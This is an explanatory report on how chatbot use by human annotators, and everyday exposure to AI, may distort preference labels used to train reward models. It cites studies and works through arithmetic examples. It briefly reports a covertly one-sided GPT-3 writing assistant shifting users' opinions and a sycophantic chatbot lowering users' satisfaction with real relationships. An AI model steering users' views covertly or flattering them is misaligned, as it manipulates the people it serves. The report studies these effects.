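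Higher pay doesn't necessarily make raters less likely to use AI. A specialist earning $150 an hour has much more to lose than a rater earning $15, as long as her project continues. But companies pay such rates for difficult judgments. These take the most effort, so they may be the ones she is most tempted to give to a chatbot.

### Random and deliberately wrong ratings

A label can also be worthless without any AI involvement. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox they wanted to sabotage the models, so they either ignored the responses and chose at random or picked the worst one. They weren't sure how much difference this made, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

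The effect of random or deliberately wrong labels depends on how many annotators enter them. Suppose 90% of honest annotators prefer response A to response B, which corresponds to a score difference of 2.20 under the Bradley–Terry model. If 10% of annotators choose at random, A's share of the labels falls to 86% and the score difference to 1.82. If that 10% instead enter the opposite of their honest preference, A's share falls to 82% and the score difference to 1.52. An annotator who reverses her labels thus moves the share twice as far as one who chooses at random. A would still win in both cases, and one such annotator among hundreds would barely change the result. But if only one annotator labels each pair, no other label offsets a bad one on that pair.

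Reviewers could easily mistake careless rating for AI use, because both can be very fast. An annotator might also do both, clicking at random and then asking a chatbot to invent the written justification.

Agreement with other annotators is a better way to tell these cases apart. On the pair above, two honest annotators who judge independently agree 82% of the time. Someone who chooses at random agrees with an honest annotator 50% of the time, and someone who reverses her verdicts does so 18% of the time. An annotator who copies a chatbot that picks the popular response agrees with honest annotators 90% of the time, more often than they agree with one another. A company that removes people for low agreement would therefore remove the annotator who reverses her verdicts but keep the one who copies the chatbot.

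## How do labels change when annotators consult a model?

Annotators who see a language model's suggestion often adopt it, so their labels move toward the model's and agree more with one another. This can make labels more accurate when the question has a checkable answer, but on a matter of taste it can replace the annotator's preference with the model's. The most detailed experiment on subjective labels asked people to tag themes in conversations, a different task from choosing between two chatbot responses, so its numbers are only a rough guide to preference labeling.

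### Suggested labels on a subjective task

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, collected more than 7,000 annotations from 410 people on Prolific. Their main dataset was 200 quotations from New Yorkers discussing Covid-19 and vaccination. Five annotators read each quotation and ticked whichever of 20 themes applied, such as the influence of family and friends or mistrust of the vaccine. A theme counted if at least three of the five ticked it.

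A control group worked without help, while three other groups saw the themes that GPT-4 had picked for each quotation. One group saw them in a line of text headed "Suggested tags", another saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, and the third saw the suggested boxes already highlighted. The researchers also repeated the plain "Suggested tags" version with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1 70B, and with 200 quotations from conversations in Boston.

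In the control group, a majority of annotators ticked 40% of the themes GPT-4 had picked, compared with 81% to 87% in the groups that saw its suggestions. The share ticked by all five annotators rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest when the boxes were already highlighted. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent the shift. Annotators followed Llama's suggestions less closely, but a majority still ticked 65% of them.

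GPT-4's suggestions did not save time. People spent an average of 54 seconds on each quotation without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though the assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the extra time. Suggestions can speed up other tasks. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* that experts accepted 60% of the details a model had extracted from texts, and that extraction took 25% less time with the model's help. Finding and copying out details is slow work that a model can do in advance, whereas ticking a box for a quotation takes a moment once the annotator has read it. Choosing a preference label is similarly quick after reading the responses, so a suggestion probably saves an annotator little time unless she stops reading them.

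Annotators who saw suggestions said they understood the New York task better and felt more confident in their answers. They did no better or worse on test questions that nearly everyone in an earlier trial had answered the same way, but those questions were so easy that the result shows only that people were still paying attention. A company that gives more weight to annotators who say they are confident might give more weight to labels that a model has influenced.

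The researchers then used the labels as an answer key for grading the models. They calculated an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are in the key with the share of the key's labels that the model found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79. The researchers graded the same output both times, so neither model had improved. An AI company could similarly overestimate an AI judge if it tested the judge on preference labels from annotators who had consulted it.

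The assisted labels would also have changed what a researcher concluded about New Yorkers. Annotators in the control group labeled four quotations as mentioning health decisions based on data, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions in plain text labeled 19 that way.

Some of these changes may have been improvements. Someone with 20 boxes to consider can easily overlook one, and a suggestion can remind her of it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which describes a project to label what texts reveal about their speakers, gives examples of labels that a model found and people had missed. The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues can't separate such corrections from copying, because its only standard of correctness is the crowd's own labels. But the two models agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with unassisted people. This suggests that the models shared an interpretation of the themes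 that differed from most annotators', and that people who took the suggestions adopted it.

### Who lets a wrong suggestion stand?

Mistaken deference is easier to measure when there is a right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people on Prolific to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the suggestions by hand, so they knew which were wrong. Each participant saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

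Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with a favorable view accepted more wrong figures. Skeptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The association between attitudes and accuracy remained after the researchers controlled for demographics and time spent on the task.

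The mix of suggestions helped the skeptics. Four of the seven suggested figures were wrong, so a participant who rejected them all would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for one who accepted them all. If a chatbot were right nine times out of ten, routinely rejecting its answers would lower accuracy. For preference labels, the more important finding is that people who like AI are more likely to leave its answers unchanged. Beck and colleagues didn't test whether heavy chatbot users also tend to like AI. If those users do, a company comparing heavy and light users could mistake deference to suggestions for a difference in taste.

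Extra work also discouraged people from overruling the suggestion. Half of the participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, and they rejected fewer figures than the other half did, both right and wrong. Something similar could happen when a company requires a written justification for each preference label. An annotator who has asked a chatbot for its verdict probably has its reasons on the screen too, so she can reword them if she agrees but has to come up with her own if she disagrees.

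A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Some may have thought the bonus too small or too unlikely, but others probably couldn't have done better for any amount. Participants caught 82% of figures with a typing error, but only 31% of those that were wrong under the reporting rules, which they had to understand to see the problem. More money won't help annotators notice a chatbot's mistake about a subject they don't know.

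No group in this experiment worked without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of the errors people would have made anyway. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) compared choices with and without AI recommendations in a task closer to preference labeling, choosing among job candidates. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants showed little bias without recommendations but followed severely biased ones about 90% of the time. In some circumstances the recommendations influenced even people who considered them poor or unimportant. A chatbot may therefore also influence annotators who think poorly of it.

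### When consulting a model improves labels

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, however, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found a form of AI help that raised accuracy without making people defer to the model's mistakes. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, built an AI fact-checker and asked Prolific workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. They then looked at the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident.

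Unaided workers judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly. Workers who saw the fact-checker's web searches and quotations, but not its conclusion, judged 73.3% correctly. The benefit came from sentences that the fact-checker had judged correctly, where these workers were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided workers. Where the fact-checker was wrong, they did no worse than unaided workers.

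Other workers also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict. They were 84% to 86% accurate on sentences where the verdict was correct, but less accurate than unaided workers where it was wrong. These effects roughly canceled out, so there was no significant gain in accuracy overall.

The more helpful version, which showed quotations, made no significant difference in a later round, after the same pool of workers had practiced. In that round, showing the verdict along with the reasoning and a confidence score reduced accuracy. Full-time annotators may therefore gain less from an assistant than newcomers do, at least on a task they have already learned.

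Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a more direct kind of help on questions of knowledge, factuality, reading and deception. For questions GPT-5-mini was unsure about, they showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong, so people gained mainly by accepting the model's good suggestions rather than by correcting its bad ones. The model alone scored 37.7%, so having people review its answers added only 0.6 points.

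### What Skywork's comparison can show

Most of the evidence for letting preference annotators consult models comes from Skywork AI. The company told annotators to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run code. To test this protocol, Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three sets of response pairs, with a different amount of help for each set. They added each set to the training data of an existing reward model and compared the resulting average scores on a group of standard tests.

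| What annotators could use | Reward model's average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new human labels | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, with guidance on each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The full protocol gave the best result by a wide margin, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language models. Annotators got search engines and language models at the same time, so web searches might account for much of the improvement. The same people labeled all three sets, so practice could also have helped if they used the full protocol last.

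The guidance in the middle version also came from language models. For each pair, a model had described the qualities a user would want and drafted instructions for judging the responses. Only the version with a gain of 0.4 points used no AI help. Even the difference between 0.4 and 1.1 might not be due to the guidance, because the sets contained different pairs. Before annotators relabeled the three sets, reward models trained on them already differed by as much as 0.6 points.

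The results suggest that annotators did more than copy a model's verdicts. In a separate comparison by Liu and colleagues, the reward model's score rose by 2.3 points when people selected the training pairs, but by only 0.1 when language models selected them without human guidance. If annotators had simply passed on a model's verdicts, the gain should have been closer to 0.1.

Several of the tests check whether a reward model can recognize correct answers in mathematics, programming and other subjects. A higher score on these shows that the labels were more accurate, but is little evidence of whether they captured what people like. In another comparison, which does separate accuracy from preference, Skywork relabeled pairs that its annotators had already verified and counted how often the new labels matched the old ones.

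| Who relabeled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| People and language models together | 87% | 77% |

Adding language models to human judgment raised agreement by six points on objective pairs but by only one on subjective pairs. The comparison probably favors the assisted labels, because the annotators who produced the original labels could also consult models. When a model influences the answer key, later labels from similar models look better, as with GPT-4's inflated F1 score. The real gain on subjective pairs is therefore probably smaller than one point.

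### Questions of fact and matters of taste

When the choice between two responses depends on a fact, a correct label is equally good whether the annotator or a model found the answer. If a chatbot flags a wrong tax deadline in one response, an annotator who checks the date and changes her choice has improved the label. A company can measure such improvements by including pairs whose correct answers it already knows.

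On matters of taste, the company is trying to learn what people prefer, which a chatbot can at best predict. Jain and colleagues write that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. If an annotator likes the plainer of two poems but picks the ornate one because a chatbot did, her label records her preference incorrectly, even if most readers would agree with the chatbot.

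She might also change her mind for a good reason. A chatbot could point out that the plainer poem ignores half of the user's request, and she might then prefer the other one. The company can't tell from her final label whether she was persuaded or just gave in. It could ask her why she switched if it had recorded her choice before showing her the model's, as *WhoSaidIt* did.

Many response pairs involve both fact and taste. Two responses about a tax deadline may differ in the date they give and in how warmly they explain it. If the annotator asks a chatbot which response is better, she gets a single verdict that combines accuracy and tone. If she asked only about the date, the label would reflect more of her own judgment.

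People are often divided on matters of taste, so a moderate number of labels copied from a model can noticeably change the result. For *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people on Prolific chose between two arguments in each pair. Two people who judged the same pair agreed only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random clicking. Agreement would be the same if about 67% of people preferred one argument in every pair and 33% preferred the other.

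### What a reward model learns from copied labels

Suppose unaided annotators choose the longer of two otherwise equally good responses 55% of the time, and a language model chooses it 80% of the time. The model's stronger preference is plausible. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that language models used as judges favored responses with diverse citations more strongly than people did. Two of those judges, Gemma and Qwen, also strongly preferred longer responses.

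If 30% of the labels copy the model and the other 70% are honest, the pool chooses A this often:

0.70 × 55% + 0.30 × 80% = 62.5%

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score difference that fits these labels equals the log-odds of choosing A, or ln(A's share / B's share). This is ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 for unaided annotators and ln(0.625/0.375) = 0.51 for the mixed pool. The reward model therefore learns a preference for length about two and a half times as strong as that of unaided annotators, and training pushes the assistant toward longer responses than they would have chosen.

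The size of the error depends on how many labels copy the model:

| Share of labels that copy the model | Pool chooses A | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.0% | 0.20 |
| 1% | 55.3% | 0.21 |
| 5% | 56.3% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 57.5% | 0.30 |
| 30% | 62.5% | 0.51 |
| 100% | 80.0% | 1.39 |

The effect is negligible at 1%, the rate that chat histories suggest for Prolific submissions in general. At 5%, which one heavy user among 20 annotators could produce, the learned preference is about a quarter too strong.

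Copying from a model that usually chose short responses could even reverse the preference. If that model chose A only 20% of the time, the reward model would favor the shorter response once annotators copied more than one label in seven.

The same calculation applies if every annotator sees the model's choice and defers to it on a random 30% of pairs. The pool again chooses A 62.5% of the time. No one in such a pool would look like a cheat, and removing the worst offenders wouldn't solve the problem.

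### Agreement between people who asked the same model

Companies often collect several labels for each pair and take the majority vote, partly to cancel out individual mistakes. If two of three annotators copy the same model's answer, that answer becomes the final label, even if the third annotator, the only one who actually judged the pair, disagrees.

Agreement would be higher when annotators copied a model than when they worked unaided. With the percentages in the length example, three unaided annotators would all agree on about 26% of response pairs. If two of them copied the model and the third judged independently, all three would agree on 53%, and the average agreement between two annotators would rise from about 51% to 69%. A manager who saw only these numbers might conclude that the instructions had become clearer or the annotators more skilled.

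Majority voting works against occasional copying. If each label has a 1% chance of being a copy, independently of the others, at least two of three labels will be copies on about three pairs in 10,000. If the chance is 30%, this will happen on about 22% of pairs. But annotators probably don't consult a model at random. If they do so mostly for difficult pairs and copy 60% of their labels there, copied labels will decide the vote on about 65% of those pairs. Voting would then protect mainly the easy pairs, even though the company most wanted several opinions on the difficult ones.

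Agreement between annotators can be misleading even when nobody deliberately copies the model. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, annotators could reject any suggestion they reviewed, yet all five ticked the model's suggested themes several times as often as the control group did. The researchers warn that shared suggestions raise the usual measures of agreement even when the model is no more accurate than the people.

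A company can still learn from agreement rates if it knows how often annotators agree without a model. In the test with pairs of arguments, two people agreed 56% of the time. If annotators agreed on 80% of similar pairs, they might have received very precise instructions or asked the same chatbot. The company could find out by having a few people label some of those pairs under supervision, without a model.

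## How could everyday AI use change a person's ratings?

Everyday AI use could make a person like a chatbot's style more or less, and there is some evidence for both. No known experiment has assigned people different amounts of AI use and then had them all rate the same chatbot responses. The closest are three trials in which people talked to a chatbot regularly for three or four weeks. The researchers asked how much participants enjoyed the chatbot, how satisfied they were with their social lives, or whom they would rather talk to about personal matters, and none of those answers is a preference label.

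Suppose two responses explain equally well how to cancel a gym membership. Response A praises the question, lists the steps in bullet points under bold headings, and ends by offering more help. Response B gives the same steps in a plain paragraph. An annotator who talks every day to an assistant that writes like A might choose differently from someone who rarely uses AI, for several reasons.

| What daily use may do | Effect on her choice |
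|---|---|
| Make the style familiar | She chooses A more often |
| Make the style tiresome | She chooses A less often |
| Set her standard for a good response | She chooses A more often if B lacks something she now expects |
| Teach her to recognize AI prose | She chooses A less often if she dislikes text that sounds like AI |
| Change her opinions | No effect on this pair, but an effect on pairs that take sides |

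### Liking what is familiar or easy to read

People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, even if they learn nothing new about them. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) cites a 1968 paper on the effect by Robert Zajonc and a later theory that people like whatever they can process quickly. The studies it draws on used visual material such as symbols and pictures of objects. Extending the effect to the layout of a chatbot's answers is a guess, but a reasonable one, since daily users know where in an answer to look for the main point.

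One experiment shows that many readers enjoy AI writing without knowing that AI wrote it. In the experiment, 101 people on Prolific read pairs of short stories on the same theme. One story in each pair had won a fiction competition, and GPT-4o had written the other from a one-sentence premise. Readers enjoyed GPT-4o's story more in 67% of votes. Ease of reading seems to be part of the reason. Among readers who defined kitsch as writing that is easy to read and instantly accessible, the chance of enjoying GPT-4o's story more was 80% when they judged it the kitschier of the two, compared with 52% when they judged the human story kitschier.

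This doesn't show that exposure made AI writing easy or pleasant to read. AI companies train chatbots to produce text that people like, so someone who had never used one might still prefer GPT-4o's story. If so, heavy and light users would both lean toward that story, and comparing them would show no difference.

If familiarity affects ratings, daily users of two different assistants should each favor responses in their own assistant's style over equally good responses in the other's. A general liking for easy-to-read text would instead lead both groups to favor the same style.

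### Tiring of a repeated style

In one experiment, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found that people tired of one style and grew to like another. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, that ranged from cold and formal to warm and friendship-seeking. They set the warmth by adjusting the model's internal activations, which is harder for a user to override than a written instruction. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated each conversation on scales from 0 to 100.

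After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen by 0.17 points per conversation while ratings of the cold versions had risen by 0.19. About half of the change came from people tiring of warmth and half from people getting used to the cold versions. If both trends continued, the difference would disappear after about 12 more conversations, but a four-week trial can't show whether they would.

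Ratings of helpfulness were almost the same for warm and cold versions throughout the month. An annotator who has tired of her assistant's manner might therefore give response A less credit for its praise and offer of help but still find its instructions as useful as ever. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used to train AI overstate how much people will like a warm assistant in the long run.

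The results may be weaker evidence about preference labels than they seem, because each participant rated only one version. Someone who talks to the same chatbot every day may get used to its manner, whether warm or cold, and give it a middling score. Ratings of the warm and cold versions would then converge, even if each person's choice between the two side by side stayed the same. Boredom with the study can't fully explain the results, because ratings of the cold versions went up.

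The trial also gives a reason not to assume that heavy users of a chatbot like it. At the end of the month, people who had talked to the warm versions were about 6 points out of 100 more interested in AI companionship than those who had talked to the cold ones, even though they had found the conversations less and less engaging. An annotator who uses a chatbot for hours a day may be tired of how it writes.

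### A standard set by one's usual assistant

People may also judge what they read against what they usually get. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that people compare chatbots and friends in this way. The study randomly assigned 1,364 adults in the United States to one of three versions of GPT-4o or to no chatbot. One version was sycophantic, agreeing with users and supporting their views, while the others were neutral or challenging. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks.

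Users of the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. Users of the neutral version felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. Among users of the sycophantic version, that gap was only 0.13 points. The narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. This fits the idea that the chatbot had become the standard of comparison, but it isn't proof, because the researchers randomized which chatbot people used, not the size of the gap. The effect was also small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory.

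An annotator who uses an AI assistant every day may become harder to please without changing which of two responses she prefers. She might score both one point lower and still prefer the same one. Her choice changes only when one response meets her new standard and the other doesn't. For example, if her assistant always lists its sources, she may start to count a missing source as a fault. Otherwise, a higher standard would mainly affect the scores annotators give to single responses, and perhaps how often they reject both responses in a pair, which NVIDIA allowed its annotators to do.

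The two trials had conflicting results on one point, whether people feel more understood by a chatbot over time. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbot over the weeks, while in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, they felt less understood over time by every version. The models, topics and questions all differed, so either result could be specific to its setting.

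The topic of conversation seems to matter as much as the amount. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for talking about personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9% overall. It rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among people assigned personal topics, but hardly changed among those assigned non-personal topics (20.2% to 19.0%). Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it can't show how users differ from non-users. But the researchers assigned the topics at random, so the difference between the groups is good evidence that the kind of use matters. An annotator who uses a chatbot only for help with spreadsheets may have the same taste in emotional advice as someone who has never used one.

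A short conversation with an AI can change what people say they want, at least briefly. In two further experiments, Shi and colleagues had people talk about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterward, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of the others. Such effects may not last. Kirk and colleagues gave another 1,506 people a single conversation with one of their versions of an AI, and a month later the AI's warmth had made no measurable difference to people's interest in AI companionship.

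### Recognizing AI prose

Some frequent users become very good at recognizing AI prose. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to read 60 articles, half by journalists and half by GPT-4o, and say which ones AI had written. The four who didn't use language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about half of the human ones, which is little better than guessing. The five who often used them for writing caught 93% and rarely flagged a human article. These five then read 240 more articles, some by other models and some that the researchers had altered to avoid detection. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong on only one.

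Practice may well explain the difference, since nobody told the readers which answers were right. But the researchers didn't assign people to use AI. They found one excellent detector among their first five readers, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. People who edit or write copy may notice prose habits that others miss, however much AI they use. Skill also varied by model. One of the final five, who had never used Claude, missed a fifth of its articles and mislabeled 30% of the human ones in that batch as AI, though three others who hadn't used it did well. Another caught only 17% of the articles by o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model.

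Both responses an annotator compares come from AI, so she gains little from recognizing AI writing. The skill could still affect her label by making her notice certain habits. The experts in this study looked for overused words such as "crucial" and "testament", formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic conclusions. An annotator who has learned to spot these and finds them irritating will mark down whichever response has more of them. If a response instead sounds like an assistant she trusts, she may favor that response.

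Light users are often wrong about what AI prose looks like. The readers who had no experience using AI for writing took unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of AI, and they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Heavy and light users who dislike AI writing equally could therefore choose different responses, because heavy users might avoid clichés while light users might avoid a neutral tone.

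### The penalty for text labeled as AI-written

People usually like creative writing less when they believe AI had a part in it. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes 16 experiments in which 27,000 participants rated writing by ChatGPT. Telling them about the AI lowered their ratings by 6.2% on average, even though the text was identical. The researchers tried presenting the AI as more human and the story as a collaboration, but nothing they tried reliably reduced the effect. Shi and colleagues cite similar results for emotional support, where people find the same kind of message less empathetic when it is labeled as AI.

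In preference labeling, most of this penalty should cancel out, because annotators know that both responses come from AI. If ratings of 80 and 60 each fall by 6.2%, they become 75 and 56, and the first response keeps nearly all of its lead. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since the Michigan experiments tested how a text's ratings change when readers learn that AI was involved.

The penalty would not fully cancel if one response sounded more like AI than the other. Suppose response A would score 2 and response B would score 1 if annotators didn't care about their origin, and 73% of annotators should therefore choose A. If annotators take 0.5 off A for sounding like AI but only 0.1 off B, the difference shrinks to 0.6 and A's share falls to 65%. If a company compared a chatbot's response with a contractor's answer, and annotators could tell which was which, the penalty would fall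 only on the chatbot's response. When annotators score single responses, there is no penalty on a second response to offset the first.

The type of request probably matters too. The Michigan researchers attribute the penalty to a feeling that AI writing is inauthentic, a complaint that fits a wedding speech better than a spreadsheet formula. They leave open whether the penalty will persist, shrink or reverse as AI text becomes more common. Their last experiments ran in June 2024, and heavy AI users may already differ from light users in how much they mind AI writing.

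### Adopting opinions from AI

An assistant can also change what its users think about the subject of a response. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. Two others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. In a survey afterward, 45% of people whose assistant favored social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The assistant that argued against social media shifted opinion about as much in the other direction.

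Few participants noticed the assistant's bias. Only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced when they opposed the person's own view, and only 10% did when they supported it. The survey came soon after the writing, so the change may have been brief. The assistant was deliberately one-sided, so an ordinary chatbot presumably has a weaker effect on any one question, but people consult it about many more.

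*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports that people's own judgments drifted toward the bias of an AI whose answers they had been shown. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and said whether the average expression was more happy or more sad. The correct answer was "more sad" half the time, and after practice 50 participants gave that answer 49.9% of the time. In 300 more rounds, they gave an answer and then saw that of an AI whose answer was "more sad" about 65% of the time. By the last of six blocks, 61.4% of the answers they gave before seeing the AI's were "more sad". Because they gave these answers first, simple copying can't explain the drift. People who saw other participants' answers instead of an AI's showed no significant drift.

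Another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments is closer to everyday exposure, because participants only looked at AI output and got no advice from it. They first chose which of six faces, differing in race and sex, was most likely to belong to a financial manager. They then looked at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men. When they chose again, the share of choices that were White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The researchers didn't test how long the change lasted.

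The same kind of learning can improve a person's judgment. When participants estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right, working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, again on answers they gave before seeing the algorithm's. A year with a reliable chatbot might likewise help an annotator compare factual answers more accurately, but she may not know which of her habits came from it. Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had influenced them equally.

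If annotators adopt an AI assistant's opinions, this would affect their choices between responses that take different positions, but not their choice between the gym responses. When positions differ, frequent users of the same assistant should lean toward its position and agree with one another more than light users do. A company that tested only for differences in length or tone would miss this.

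### Blind tests with different kinds of reader

Readers can disagree about AI writing so strongly that a reward model would learn opposite preferences depending on whose ratings it was trained on. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had both writers with graduate training and AI models (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Then 28 readers with the same graduate training and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which.

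When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the trained readers judged the AI passage better written about 27% of the time, and the general readers about 57%. These percentages follow from the paper's odds ratios, 0.13 and 1.82, which divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the AI passage would score about 1.0 lower than the human one with the trained readers and about 0.3 higher with the general readers. A reward model built from the trained readers' labels would steer an assistant away from the AI passages' style, and one built from the general readers' labels would steer it toward that style.

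The trained readers seem to have objected to how the AI passages were written. The higher a passage scored on an automatic AI detector, the less likely they were to choose it, but this wasn't true of the general readers. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the detector flagged 3% of its passages, down from 97%. The trained readers now judged the AI passage better written 58% of the time, and the general readers 70%.

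The groups differed in literary training, which doesn't measure how well they knew AI prose, since someone with a graduate degree in writing may use a chatbot every hour or never. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) also compared kinds of reader rather than amounts of exposure. It found a similar division among 101 readers in five sets of ratings. One group, mostly non-experts, cared more about readability and rich vocabulary, and the other, mostly experts, cared more about how a story developed its themes and emotions.

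The 67% vote for GPT-4o's stories can't settle the question either. Klinge and colleagues divided their readers into four groups by what each reader meant by "kitsch". All four groups enjoyed GPT-4o's stories more, by margins that didn't differ significantly. The groups disagreed mainly about whether kitsch was bad. Readers who used the word to mean bad art rarely enjoyed a story they called kitsch, while those who used it to mean easy reading usually did.

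These differences between readers could distort a comparison between raters who use AI heavily and those who don't. If the heavy users are mostly professional writers, they may reject AI clichés because of their training, and a company could mistake this for an effect of exposure to AI. The same problem applies to the expert detectors hired by Russell and colleagues, because they used AI for tasks such as editing and copywriting.

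### When opposite effects cancel out

A company could also find no difference between heavy and light users even though exposure had changed many people's taste. Suppose light users choose response A 55% of the time. Half of the heavy users have come to like its style and choose it 65% of the time, while the other half have tired of it and choose it 45%. The heavy users' average is also 55%, so a reward model trained on their labels would learn the same slight preference for A.

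The balance might not last. If the fond users tired of the style too, the heavy users' average would fall to 45%, and the reward model would begin to favor B even though the company had kept the same instructions and annotators. To detect this early, the company would have to look at each annotator's choices separately, and it would need many choices from each. Two annotators with identical taste will often differ by 20 percentage points by chance if each judges 20 such pairs, but almost never if each judges 400.

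## Do frequent AI users rate responses differently in existing data?

No known published analysis answers this question, although a public dataset from 2023 contains most of the information needed. Researchers have used it to test whether frequent users say they want different things from AI and whether their ratings match their stated priorities more closely, and found no clear difference in either. But nobody seems to have checked whether frequent users give more or less credit for length, formatting or tone, where a shift in taste would probably appear.

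### What PRISM asked its raters

The dataset is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In November and December 2023, 1,500 Prolific workers born in 75 countries filled in a survey, and 1,396 of them then talked to chatbots. Each wrote an opening message, read replies from up to four of 21 language models, and rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the rater couldn't see. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a good response, so ratings could reflect personal taste more than they would under instructions like NVIDIA's. When two replies to the same message got different scores, the scores also provide a preference label.

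The survey came before the conversations and asked about AI use:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| "How familiar are you with AI language models like ChatGPT?" | Very 424, somewhat 920, not at all 156 |
| "Have you directly used or communicated with an AI language model", with ChatGPT, Bard and Claude among the examples | Yes 1,162, no 259, unsure 79 |
| Indirect use, through products such as LinkedIn's post-writing tool | Yes 1,104, no 215, unsure 181 |
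| "How often do you use or communicate with AI language models?" | Every day 110, every week 316, more than once a month 291, once per month 374, less than once a year 162, not asked 247 |

The codebook repeats the direct-use question where the indirect-use question should be, probably by mistake, so the exact wording of the indirect-use question is uncertain.

Frequency of use is the most useful of these measures for comparing raters, but it is rough. Only the 1,253 people who reported direct or indirect use saw the question. The options jump from once a month to less than once a year, so someone who had tried ChatGPT four times since its release a year earlier had no accurate answer. The survey also didn't ask which model people used most or how long they spent with AI, so someone who asks a chatbot one question a day and someone who works with it for hours each day would both answer "every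 day".

Kirk and colleagues also asked those 1,253 people what they used AI for. About 49% said research, 37% professional writing, 27% programming, 21% casual conversation and 8% relationship advice. These answers could be valuable because the ChatGPT trial with assigned topics suggests that the kind of use matters as well as the amount. But the codebook's count for each purpose is 247 too high, apparently because it includes the people who never saw the question. A few participants also wrote in uses such as "Doing Prolific tests", which may mean that they used AI to complete studies, or only that they had taken part in studies about AI.

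Other preference datasets are less useful for this question. Kirk and colleagues list limited information about raters as a common gap, and they compare PRISM with five early studies that did publish some. The comparison covers gender, sexual orientation, age, ethnicity, education and country, but not AI use. All five studies appeared before ChatGPT, when hardly any rater could have been a daily AI user.

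### What frequent users say they want

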